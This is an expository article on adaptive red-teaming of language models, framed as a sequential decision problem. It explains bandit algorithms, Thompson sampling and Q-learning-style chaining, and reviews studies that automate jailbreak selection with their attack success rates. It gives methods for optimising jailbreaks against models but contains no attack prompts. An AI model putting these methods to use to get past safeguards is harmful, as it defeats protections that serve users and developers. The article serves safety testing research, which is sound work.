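# Adaptive red-teaming as a sequential decision problem

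## What it means to treat red-teaming as a decision problem

Red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before someone with worse intentions does. Attacks on language models are mostly text. A tester sends the model messages and looks for replies its developer meant to rule out, such as dangerous instructions, a leaked secret or agreement with a user's delusion. People still do some of this work, but much of it is now automated, with one language model writing the messages and another answering them.

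The target is the AI system under test. The attacker, which may be a person, a program or a second model, chooses and sends the test inputs. The judge scores whether, or how strongly, the target failed. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, use a ready-made safety classifier as the judge, and the score is the probability it assigns to the label "unsafe". Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, use a general language model, which grades each turn of a conversation between 0 and 1 for one named behaviour. Their attacker, which they call an auditor, tests for sycophancy or blackmail as well as for forbidden content.

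The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts or of test goals that the judge counts as failures, so its meaning depends on how the judge defines failure. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's Fable model under the same adaptive search and reported an ASR of 8.75% for the newer version and 5.02% for the older. Much of the older model's advantage under this search came from refusing to engage, as it answered only 56.1% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 76.4% for the newer version. Among answered prompts, the rates were 12.1% for the newer version and 9.7% for the older.

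### Fixed test sets and adaptive tests

The easiest way for a developer to test a model is to write a list of a few hundred attacks, send each one to the model and count the model's failures. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail), calls an attack static if its content does not depend on the defended model. An adaptive attacker instead queries one particular model repeatedly and adjusts the attack based on the model's responses.

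Scores on fixed lists of attacks can badly overstate how robust a defence is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) took a defence with a reported ASR of 2% on a static benchmark and reached 96% in the same setting with an adaptive search. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and found that some with low static rates had an ASR of up to 50% once the attacker could optimise against them. Some of that second gap may come from the choice of cases, because the static rates cover 420 cases and the adaptive rates cover only a "vulnerable subset" of 40, as running every adaptive attack on every case was impractical. An adaptive attacker also makes more calls to the target on each case, so static and adaptive rates differ in effort as well as method.

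An adaptive attack that finds nothing is harder to interpret. *RAISED* describes runs of a published attack-optimising program whose reward stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence. *RAISED* rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness, because a search that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from and may simply be a poor search. An adaptive test is therefore only as informative as the attacker's rule for choosing the next message, and the mathematics of such rules is well developed.

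### The parts of a Markov decision process

Richard Bellman introduced the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty, in 1957. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it to search for near-collisions in simulated air traffic. Their paper, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, defines an MDP by five components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ (gamma). Belaire and colleagues, and Jao and Lampinen, specify these components for a conversation in nearly the same way.

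| Part | General meaning | In a red-teaming conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The situation in which the agent chooses | The conversation so far |
| Action, a | What the agent does | The attacker's next message |
| Transition, P | The probability of each next state, given the state and the action | The target's random reply, which joins the history |
| Reward, R | A number that follows the action | The judge's score |
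| Discount factor, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | How much less a late failure of the target counts than an immediate one |

The transition is random because a language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the target can refuse a message one time and fail the test the next, even when the conversation so far is identical. Some versions include more in the state. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) adds the goal of the test and the attacker's private reasoning at each turn. The state needs the goal because a reply that counts as a failure under one goal may be acceptable under another. The target never sees the private reasoning, which can only affect what the attacker does next.

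The judge is part of the attacker's environment, even though the same team usually runs both. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of learning from reward by trial and error), assigns to the environment whatever the agent cannot change at will, however well the agent understands it. An attacker may know exactly how the judge works, but it still cannot give itself a score of 1.

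A policy, written π, is the attacker's rule of choice. For each state it gives the probability of each possible next message. One run from the opening to the end is an episode, and it typically stops when the target fails or when the conversation reaches a limit on turns. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with each one shrunk by γ for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

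If γ is 0.9, a success on the tenth message is worth about 0.39 (0.9⁹) times as much as a success on the first. Researchers have to choose γ themselves. Jao and Lampinen use 0.9 and lacked the computing budget to try other values, while Lee and colleagues use 1 because their simulations stop after a limited number of steps. If the only reward is a 1 on success, setting γ to 1 makes the expected return equal to the probability that the target fails before the conversation ends. A lower γ adds a preference for short conversations.

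The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the return to expect from state s onward when the attacker follows π. The value of an action, Qπ(s,a), is the return to expect from sending message a in state s and following π after that. These definitions lead to the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can come next:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ Vπ(s′) ]

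The term in square brackets is the value of one reply, which is its score plus the discounted value of the conversation from that point on. The inner sum averages this value over the target's possible replies, and the outer sum averages the result over the messages the policy might send. After the episode ends, the remaining value is 0.

This equation evaluates a policy that the attacker already has. To find the best one, replace the average over messages by a maximum. The result is the Bellman optimality equation, here for states and then for actions:

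V⋆(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ V⋆(s′) ]

Q⋆(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′,a′) ]

An attacker who knew V⋆ would have to think only one message ahead, because V⋆ already accounts for everything that could follow. An attacker who knew Q⋆ would not have to think ahead at all and could simply pick the message with the highest Q⋆ value. Most methods in this field approximate one of these two functions through backups, which revise the value of an earlier state using the values of the states after it.

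### A shop assistant and a discount code

For example, a shop's chat assistant must not reveal a discount code. The judge scores each reply 1 if it contains the code and 0 otherwise. The tester can open by asking for the code outright, which succeeds with probability 0.10 and ends the episode either way. The other opening always scores 0 but leads to a state where the next question succeeds with probability 0.40, after which the episode ends.

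The calculation starts at the end and works backwards, with γ at 0.9:

- V⋆(after the other opening) = 0.40
- Q⋆(start, ask outright) = 0.10
- Q⋆(start, other opening) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36
- V⋆(start) = the larger of 0.10 and 0.36 = 0.36

A tester who considers only the immediate score compares 0.10 with 0, asks for the code outright, and gets it in 10% of conversations, when 40% was possible. The third line, the backup, is the key step because it gives credit to a message that scored nothing itself.

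Choosing between the openings by tossing a fair coin is also a policy, and the ordinary Bellman equation gives its value as half of 0.10 plus half of 0.36, or 0.23. The better opening depends on the discount factor γ. The patient opening is worth 0.40γ and the direct question is worth 0.10, so the patient opening is better for any γ above 0.25. An attacker with a lower γ would ask directly, which is the right choice by its own standard because it gives little weight to anything after the first reply.

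Writers differ over where they attach the reward. Jao and Lampinen attach it to the state, so the score of a reply belongs to the conversation that now contains the reply, and reaching that conversation already discounts the score by one factor of γ. The direct question then contributes 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 to the value of the start, and the other opening contributes 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.324. Every value at the start shrinks by the same factor, so the choice is unchanged.

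The example takes only four lines to solve because it has two decision points and known probabilities. Real tests have more decision points and unknown probabilities. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an exact solution requires accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computation to finish, and states that meet the Markov assumption (discussed below). Backgammon meets the first and third requirements but not the second, since it has about 10²⁰ states and solving its Bellman equation would take today's fastest computers thousands of years. Conversations are even harder to solve exactly. A tester who considers just two candidate messages at each of twelve turns faces 4,096 sequences of messages, before counting the different replies that each message could bring. Testers also don't know probabilities like the example's 0.10 and 0.40 beforehand, so they have to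 estimate them from repeated attempts.

### Bandit problems, regret and UCB1

A tester who uses a try to learn one option's success rate cannot use it on the option that looks best so far. This conflict between exploration and exploitation is easiest to study without states, as a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs where a choice does not change the later situation. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. In red-teaming, the options are strategies, meaning named kinds of attack that a tester can apply to many requests. The tester picks one, runs it in a fresh conversation, notes the judge's score and then picks again.

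Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, measure a rule of choice by its regret, the expected loss from not having used the best option every time:

Regret after n tries = n μ⋆ − Σⱼ μⱼ E[Tⱼ(n)]

Here μⱼ is the true average reward of option j, μ⋆ is the highest of these averages, and E[Tⱼ(n)] is the expected number of times the rule picks option j in n tries.

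Suppose a tester has tried strategy A 20 times with 6 successes, and strategy B 4 times with 1. A has averaged 0.30 and B 0.25, so a tester who always exploits keeps using A, perhaps permanently. But four tries are very little evidence about B. If the true rates were 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, each try of A would yield 0.1 fewer successes on average than a try of B. The 20 tries of A would add up to a regret of 2, which would keep growing for as long as the tester stayed with A.

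Auer and colleagues' rule, UCB1 (from "upper confidence bound"), corrects for this by adding to each average a bonus that is large when the evidence is thin. After trying every option once, the tester always takes the one with the highest index:

index of option j = average reward of j + √( 2 ln n / nⱼ )

where n is the number of tries so far across all options and nⱼ the number spent on option j. In the example n is 24.

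| | Successes / tries | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 6 / 20 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Strategy B | 1 / 4 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.51 |

UCB1 picks the less tried strategy next. The bonus comes from a bound on how far an average of nⱼ scores between 0 and 1 can plausibly fall below the true rate, so the index is an optimistic estimate of that rate. It is so optimistic that if B now failed every time, UCB1 would try it seven more times before returning to A.

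In exchange, the tester gets a guarantee that the expected regret of UCB1 grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of tries, as Auer and colleagues prove. Lai and Robbins had earlier shown that no rule can do better than logarithmic growth in the long run. If the tester instead picks an option at random in a constant share of tries, regret grows linearly, because those random picks keep landing on worse options.

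For red-teaming, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With two strategies whose true rates differ by 0.10, the main term of the bound is 8 ln n / 0.10. At 24 tries that is about 254 lost successes, although always choosing the worse strategy would lose only 2.4 on average. The bound drops below this worst case only after about 7,100 tries. Auer and colleagues ran their own experiments for 100,000 plays each, which is easy with simulated slot machines but expensive when every play is a conversation with a large model. They also tried a variant that uses the observed variance of the scores. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a bound for it. A tester with a few hundred calls available should probably treat UCB1 as a sensible rule of thumb and not rely on the theorem.

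Whether red-teaming is a bandit problem depends on what counts as one choice. If the choice is the next message, the discount-code example is not a bandit problem, because the opening changes what the next question can achieve. A bandit rule that scored first messages by their immediate reward would settle on asking outright. If the choice is a complete script ("ask outright", or "open the other way, then ask"), every script starts from an empty conversation, and UCB1 would eventually find the longer script. This approach stops working when scripts have many steps, because the number of possible scripts multiplies with each step and UCB1 treats each script as a separate option, even when two differ only in their last message. According to Belaire and colleagues, most earlier automated red-teaming treated the task as a bandit problem, including some methods that improved prompts over many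 rounds but made each round an independent attempt.

*Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) uses a set-up on the border between a bandit problem and an MDP. The attacker remembers every earlier exchange, while the target receives each message with no history. The paper presents this as an MDP, which is reasonable from the attacker's side because it plans from a growing memory. But earlier messages can't affect how the target responds to later ones, so the attacker gains only information from them, as in a bandit problem.

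### When the Markov assumption holds

Under the Markov assumption, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. A conversation can meet this requirement almost by construction if the tester takes the full history as the state and the target stays fixed. A language model draws each token (a word or part of one) with a probability that depends on the text before it, so Belaire and colleagues write the transition probability as the product of these token probabilities, given the history and the new message. A secret system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, does not violate the assumption as long as it never changes, because the transition probabilities stay fixed even though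 the attacker does not know them.

When the state is the full history, hardly any state occurs twice. A tester cannot average the outcomes of a conversation that happens once, and so has to treat similar conversations as the same state. The assumption usually starts to fail at this step. Suppose the tester of the shop assistant records only the turn number, and there is also a clumsy opening after which the next question succeeds with probability 0.05. Both openings now lead to a state called "turn two". If the tester has used them equally often, the estimate for that state is 0.225, which is wrong after either opening, and the tester can no longer use a backup from that state to tell a good first message from a bad one.

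The assumption can also fail because of the target. An assistant may keep notes on a user from earlier sessions that do not appear in the current transcript, and an agent that uses tools may act on files or results the attacker cannot see. Either makes the problem partially observable. Developers also replace the target, and values learned on one version can be badly wrong for the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports attack success rates of 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its point release.

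The judge can also break this formulation if its score depends on something outside the transcript. Slightly different scores on repeated readings of one transcript do no damage, because the theory allows for random rewards. But if a tester rewards only kinds of failure that nobody has found before, the reward depends on all the earlier conversations. The same reply can then score 1 today and 0 tomorrow, so the state needs to include the record of past findings as well.

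## Choosing from a library of attack strategies with bandit methods

A tester who runs every attack in a fresh conversation faces a bandit problem. UCB1 is a natural way to choose from a short list of strategies, but it starts by trying each one once, and public collections now hold thousands.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One, 2026) uses a collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 strategies, which it calls tactics. They come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that other researchers gathered from the internet. Pairing one request with one strategy gives about 672 million options, and adding a second strategy gives more than 8 trillion. WildTeaming, the red-teaming system that the dataset comes from, combines requests and strategies at random. It tries a wide range of combinations, but a success doesn't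 affect what it tries next. Adaptive Instruction Composition replaces the random choice with a learned one.

Each trial has five steps:

1. The program draws 500 combinations at random from the library.
2. A small neural network predicts the reward of each one, and the program picks one by Thompson sampling (explained below).
3. The program puts the chosen request and strategy into an instruction for the attacker, a language model called Mixtral-8x7B, which writes the message.
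4. The target replies, and the judge, a safety classifier called Llama-Guard-2, scores the exchange 1 or 0.
5. The program adjusts the network to fit the results so far.

After a success, the program blocks that exact combination, so it cannot earn the same reward twice. The first step uses a random draw because scoring all 672 million combinations before every message would take far too long. Drawing 1,000 or 1,500 combinations made no measurable difference to the final ASR.

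### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the tester picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. To do this, the tester keeps a probability distribution over each option's true success rate, draws one number at random from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. If scores are 0 or 1 and the tester starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, an option's distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(s + 1, f + 1).

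Take the earlier strategies A, with 6 successes in 20 tries, and B, with 1 in 4.

| | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | Beta(7, 15) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Strategy B | Beta(2, 4) | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The draw for B is higher than the draw for A about 50% of the time, so Thompson sampling picks each strategy about equally often, whereas UCB1 is certain to pick B. After B fails seven more times, UCB1 would return to A, but Thompson sampling would still pick B about 12% of the time. Thompson sampling explores without an explicit bonus because a strategy with little evidence has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a high draw.

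Counting successes and failures works for two strategies, but not for 672 million combinations when the tester has 10,000 trials, because almost every combination would go untried and keep its starting distribution. The tester therefore has to estimate each combination's success rate from its characteristics as well as from any trials of it.

### How one success raises the estimates of untried combinations

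A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Zymet and colleagues use an embedding model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. It produces 768 numbers for each request or strategy, which they compress to 10. The network takes the 20 numbers for a request and a strategy and predicts the reward, using only 2,201 adjustable weights. Methods that predict rewards from a description of the option or the situation are called contextual bandits.

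The network's output is only a best guess, and Thompson sampling also needs a measure of uncertainty. For a combination with description x, the program draws its score from a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μ = f(x)

σ² = λ gᵀU⁻¹g

Here f(x) is the network's prediction, and g lists how much that prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. The matrix U records how much evidence the trials so far have given about each weight. It starts as λ times the identity matrix, and after each trial ggᵀ is added to it, with g computed for the combination just tried. The variance is small when past trials have tested the weights that most affect f(x).

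The setting λ (lambda) controls exploration by changing how quickly the variance falls. It doesn't affect the initial variance, because it cancels out of the formula before the first trial. Once U has gained 1 for a particular weight, that weight contributes half its original variance if λ is 1, but only about 1% if λ is 0.01. A program with a low λ therefore soon moves from exploring to exploiting its predictions.

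All combinations share the same weights. When one combination succeeds, the program adjusts the weights to predict a higher reward for it. This also raises its predictions for combinations with similar embeddings, including ones it has never tried. A failure lowers these predictions. To test whether the layout of the embeddings mattered, Zymet and colleagues replaced them with embeddings from BERT, an older language model whose training did not arrange texts by similarity. The program learned more slowly and reached a lower ASR.

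This kind of learning generalises across options. It is not a backup, because each conversation in this system has only one attacker message and therefore no earlier message to credit.

### Results over 10,000 trials

Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials against each of three open models from 2023 and 2024. They compared random combination with two versions of their bandit, one with λ at 1 and one with a lower λ (0.1 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for the two Llama models).

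| Target | Random combination | Bandit, λ = 1 | Bandit, lower λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reported that the system more than doubled the attack success rate of random combination, but this holds only for the lower λ. With λ at 1, the success rate was 1.3 to 1.8 times that of random combination.

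The lower λ gave more successes, but λ at 1 gave the largest number of different successful requests on all three targets. Against Mistral-7B, the lower λ produced 5,673 successes from 2,613 different requests, while random combination produced 2,521 from 2,408. The bandit more than doubled the number of successes but got only 9% more requests past the target, because it often paired a request that had already worked with another strategy. With λ at 1, it produced 3,626 successes from 3,021 different requests. A team that wants to know which subjects its model handles badly should probably prefer this setting, even though the ASR is lower. The lower λ is better for finding many different strategies that work, with 4,068 against Mistral-7B compared with 2,904.

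Combining each request with three strategies also spread the successes across more requests. Against Llama-3.3-70B with λ at 0.01, the number of different successful requests rose from 1,900 to 2,725, but total successes fell by a third, from 5,579 to 3,711.

Learning added almost nothing to the running time because the three language models account for nearly all the computing. A run took 10 to 12 hours and 70 to 120 GPU hours, about as long as random combination.

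### Transfer to another target and the HarmBench result

To test transfer, Zymet and colleagues trained a bandit on one target for 10,000 trials and then used it on another for 5,000 trials without further training. The version with the lower λ scored 55.5% on Mistral-7B after training on Llama-3-70B, close to the 56.7% of a bandit trained on Mistral-7B. After training on Mistral-7B, it scored 25.4% on Llama-3-70B, well below the 45.0% from direct training but almost three times the random rate.

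These comparisons favor transfer because the figures for direct training average over the whole run, including early trials when the network had learned almost nothing. The transferred bandit had finished learning before its first trial. This probably explains why, with λ at 1, a bandit trained on Mistral-7B scored 18.4% on Llama-3-70B, while one trained on Llama-3-70B itself scored only 15.5%. A fairer test would also freeze the directly trained bandit before measuring it. Even so, all four transferred bandits beat random combination, so some of what they had learned was not specific to one model.

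HarmBench is a public list of harmful behaviours that researchers use to compare attack methods. Zymet and colleagues used 400 of them and fixed the request for each one, so the bandit chose only the strategy. It had up to 150 attempts per behaviour and needed only one success. A different classifier, trained for HarmBench, judged the attempts. The bandit succeeded on 100% of behaviours against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The best competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 97.6% and 67.2% respectively.

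These percentages are measured per behaviour, so they cannot be compared with the earlier rates, which are measured per trial. Over 150 attempts, even a modest chance of success per attempt can produce a very high score. Help Net Security pointed out that the bandit also had 10,000 training trials before the test and that the rivals' scores came from an earlier publication. The most important missing comparison is with random combination, using the same strategies and the same 150 attempts. Zymet and colleagues list no HarmBench score for it, so it is unclear how much of the success came from learning and how much from a large library and many tries.

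### How much exploration to allow

When Zymet and colleagues varied the exploration settings against Mistral-7B, the amount of exploration mattered far more than the rule used to explore. With λ at 0.01, the ASR at the end of the run was about 0.78. Replacing Thompson sampling with a neural relative of UCB1 gave about 0.75, but with a single approximate figure for each, the gap is too small to favour either rule.

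They nevertheless set λ to 0.1 for the main experiment on Mistral-7B with one strategy per request. A λ of 0.01 gave the highest ASR, but the program kept returning to the same requests, and they wanted a better balance between success and variety. The reward contained only the judge's score, so they had to adjust λ by hand to get that balance. Blocking repeated combinations did not solve the problem, because the program could always pair the same request with a new strategy.

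### Seventy known jailbreaks as bandit options

A jailbreak is a way of rewording a request to get past a model's refusal. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone without expertise could learn which published jailbreak to use on a given model. They had a bandit algorithm choose among 70 jailbreaks and tested it on 15 open models with up to 120 billion parameters. Trying every jailbreak on each of their 9,036 practice requests would take 632,520 calls to each target model. The algorithm tries one jailbreak per request, so it needs only 9,036 calls, an average of about 129 per jailbreak. They then stopped the training and tested what the algorithm had learned on 1,239 other requests.

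They compared several algorithms with different assumptions about the reward. The simple version of Thompson sampling, which counts successes and failures, assumes that each jailbreak has a fixed success rate against the target. EXP3 keeps a set of probabilities over the options and doesn't make this assumption. Its guarantee holds even if an opponent has arranged the rewards to mislead it. When the practice and test requests came from different subject areas, Thompson sampling averaged 84.6% across the 15 targets and EXP3 averaged 73.0%. An algorithm that received the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every practice request averaged 86.2%, so Thompson sampling lost less than two percentage points by observing only one of the 70 results per request.

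The strongest single jailbreak had an average success rate of about 73% across the targets, compared with 44% for the bare requests. The largest gains came on models with unusual weaknesses. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Thompson sampling reached 49%, while the jailbreak that was best on average reached 6%.

Shukla and colleagues describe this as beating the best jailbreaks, by which they mean those that work best on average across models. After practice, Thompson sampling and EXP3 choose without looking at the request, so their expected ASR cannot exceed the ASR of whichever single jailbreak works best on the target. They are useful because they discover which jailbreak that is. The study's headline figure of 97% is for attackers who try five different jailbreaks on every request and need only one to work.

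A simpler way to use the same 9,036 calls is to try all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests and keep the one that succeeds most often. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky set of requests could mislead a tester who does this. For one model, they found an ordering of the requests that led the simpler method to choose a jailbreak with an ASR of 5.1%, while Thompson sampling on the same ordering reached 67.2%. But they searched for that ordering, and a tester can avoid the problem by choosing the 129 requests at random, which would usually put each measured success rate within about nine percentage points of the true rate. For a library this small, the case for a bandit algorithm is weaker than the example suggests.

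The library's size may also explain why contextual methods did badly here. The three contextual algorithms, which used embeddings of the request, scored 69.7%, 54.1% and 47.2%, all below Thompson sampling. Shukla and colleagues are unsure why, but suspect the embeddings and the prediction methods. However, with about 129 tries per option, simple counts are already quite accurate, so a prediction from embeddings adds little. Zymet and colleagues had 10,000 tries for 672 million options, which is too few for usable counts.

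### When the attacker can invent new strategies

Bandit algorithms choose from a prewritten list of attack strategies. In *TreeTeaming*, Li, Li and Shao (2026) use a language model to extend the list during testing. They target models that accept images as well as text. The program starts with three to six strategies, grouped under broader categories in a tree, and tests each on 50 requests. At every later step, it either refines an existing strategy or creates a new one.

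The choice depends on a threshold that falls as the number of strategies N grows towards a maximum of 15:

threshold = the larger of 0.4 × (1 − N/15) and 0.1

The program refines the strategy with the highest ASR among those that have an ASR above the threshold and have been refined fewer than twice. If no strategy qualifies, it creates a new one. The threshold is 0.24 with 6 strategies and stays at 0.1 with 12 or more. The limit of two refinements keeps the program from repeatedly refining the same successful strategy.

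This rule has no term for uncertainty, which matters less than it would for UCB1 because the program tests each strategy on 50 requests before comparing it with others. But the rule also has no estimate of what a new strategy might be worth, so the threshold is a guess at how good an existing strategy must be to deserve more work. The exact threshold seems to matter little. Raising its starting value from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the ASR on one target from 92.0% to 89.6%, and results on another target were slightly better at 0.6 than at 0.4.

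Other parts of the design mattered more. When Li and colleagues replaced the tree with a plain list, the ASR on GPT-4o fell from 87.6% to 71.8%, and the strategies became more alike. On another target, a stronger model for carrying out the strategies added 13.4 percentage points, while a stronger model for choosing and inventing them added 4.2, which suggests that a good selection rule can do little for an attacker that carries out its strategies poorly.

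### When one message changes how the target receives the next

Zymet and colleagues and Shukla and colleagues both start a new conversation for every try, which satisfies the main bandit assumption. Their estimates can therefore be accurate for single messages, but they miss failures that take several messages to produce. A strategy that only sets up a later request scores 0 every time. With embeddings, each 0 also lowers the estimates for similar strategies.

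Running the same bandit inside a longer conversation doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier shop assistant example, asking for the discount code succeeds with probability 0.10 as a first message and 0.40 after the other opening. Suppose the tester uses the two openings equally often and records one average for each kind of message. Asking for the code averages 0.25 and the other opening averages 0, so the bandit algorithm almost entirely stops using the other opening. The average for asking then falls towards 0.10, because the request now rarely follows the opening that made it more likely to succeed.

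A contextual bandit can distinguish the two situations and would learn that asking succeeds 40% of the time after the other opening. But it credits each message only with its immediate reward, so it would still give that opening a value of 0 and would not learn to prefer it.

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) deals with this by fixing the order of the conversation in advance. The system moves through five phases, based on earlier manual tests, and draws on a library of 31 strategies. Before each message, it discards strategies that don't fit the phase, the type of harm or the target's latest reply, and then favours a hand-picked group. UCB1 chooses only among the strategies that remain. It also has little data, because one run covers six targets for each type of harm, with at most 15 turns per conversation, so UCB1 gets at most 90 turns to compare 31 strategies. At three tries each,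 the exploration bonus would be about 1.73, larger than any possible average reward, so UCB1 would mostly rotate through the strategies.

Shen and colleagues also tested stopping the attacker early. By their more lenient measure, the ASR was 28.6% with a stop after the second phase, 35.7% after the third and 97.6% after the fourth, the same as for the full system in the comparison run. Each later stop allows more messages, but the budget rises only from seven turns to nine between the third and fourth phases, so extra tries alone are unlikely to explain the jump. The result, from one run of 42 attacks per stopping point, fits the idea that earlier messages prepare the target for later ones. A simpler possible explanation is that the fourth phase contains stronger strategies that would work just as well in a new conversation. Distinguishing between the two would require sending the fourth-phase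 messages first.

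## Assigning value to chains of strategies

A bandit algorithm keeps one score for each strategy, so it cannot record that a strategy works well only after another one. The smallest change that fixes this is to keep a score for each ordered pair, estimating how well strategy j works when strategy i has just failed. With K strategies, the list of K scores becomes a K-by-K table. The attacker looks up the row for the strategy it used last and picks the next one from that row.

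Unlike a list, the table raises the problem of how to divide credit among the strategies in a chain. If a chain of three strategies succeeds at the third, for example, it is unclear how much the first two contributed. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, a term that *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

### The transition table in DARWIN

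*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack program around such a table, with 200 strategies and therefore 40,000 pairs. Its chains are layers on a single message, not turns of a conversation. The program applies one strategy to a harmful request and sends the result to the target. If that fails, it applies a second strategy to the rewritten message, and then a third. Each layer uses one query, and the program may try 20 chains per request, for a limit of 60 queries. The reward is 1 if the judge gives the reply the top mark of 5, and 0 otherwise, so a reply with a mark of 4 earns the same as a refusal.

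The entry T(i,j) is the preference for using strategy j right after strategy i. All entries start at 1/200, or 0.005. After each attempt, DARWIN changes the entry for the pair it has just used:

T(i,j) ← T(i,j) + α [ r + γ maxₖ T(j,k) − T(i,j) ]

Here r is the reward, the update rate α is 0.1 and γ is 0.5. The program then divides each entry in row i by the row's total, so the row sums to 1 again, and uses the results as the probabilities for drawing the next strategy.

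DARWIN's rule accounts for later strategies through the term maxₖ T(j,k), the highest entry in the row for strategy j, which represents the best known follow-up to j. This term can raise a strategy's value even after a failure. For example, if strategy k has succeeded once after strategy j, T(j,k) has risen from 0.005 to about 0.095. If the attacker now uses j after some other strategy i and fails, T(i,j) rises to 0.0092 because k has worked after j before. Under a rule that used only the observed outcome, T(i,j) would fall to 0.0045.

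This is the update rule of Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, with the last strategy as the state and the next strategy as the action. Qi and colleagues reasonably call their version "Q-learning inspired", since it differs from Q-learning in what the entries represent. In Q-learning, each entry estimates a discounted return, and several entries in the same row can be high at once. In DARWIN, each row has to add up to 1. If three strategies would each succeed 60% of the time after j, the row cannot hold 0.6 for all three. A row in which nothing has ever worked still adds up to 1. The values that DARWIN passes back are therefore only loosely related to the chance of success.

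Unlike Q-learning, the published rule also adds the value of a follow-up strategy when the chain has already ended, either by succeeding or by reaching its third strategy. DARWIN uses records of past attacks, not the table, to pick the first strategy of a chain. A success at the third step can therefore raise the preference for the second strategy, but the table has no entry for the choice of the first.

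### Passing one success back along a chain

The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the current estimate and a slightly better informed one that the attacker can make one step later. Richard Sutton proposed learning from this gap in 1988. Because the later estimate includes an estimate of what comes next, the method can start learning before the episode is over.

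An example chain has three steps, A, B and C, and succeeds every time, but only at C. The learning rate α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. The attacker updates each step's value in order as it takes the step.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step updates, after episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One-step updates, after episode 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| One-step updates, after episode 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
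| Full return, after episode 1 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Credit moves back one step per episode. In the first episode, only C gains value, because the updates for A and B use next-step values that are still zero. In the second, B's update uses C's value of 0.5, which gives B a value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. A first gains value in the third episode, when its update gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.101.

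The last row shows the alternative, Monte Carlo learning, in which the attacker waits until the episode ends and then updates the value of every step from the full return that followed it. This return is 0.81 from A, 0.9 from B and 1 from C, and the update moves each value halfway from 0 to its return. A therefore reaches 0.405 after one successful episode, while one-step updates need five to bring it to the same value.

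If every step takes one query, that is 15 queries compared with 3, even for a chain that never fails. A chain that succeeds one time in ten would need about 150 queries to produce five successes. That is well past DARWIN's limit for a single request, although DARWIN keeps its table between requests. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, describes the same problem in general terms: when the reward comes only at the end, one-step estimates stay biased for a long time because only the last step's estimate is updated with new information.

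The attacker can avoid much of this delay by storing the episode and updating C first, then B, then A. After a single success, the same one-step rule then gives values of 0.5 for C, 0.225 for B and 0.101 for A. The attacker can also replay stored episodes many times. Neither method requires additional queries to the target, because both use stored episodes.

The full return is right on average but noisy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, because it depends on every random event until the end of the episode, while a one-step update depends on one random reward and one random transition. This argument against the full return is weaker than usual in red-teaming, because if the only reward is a 1 on success, the return stays between 0 and 1 however long the chain is.

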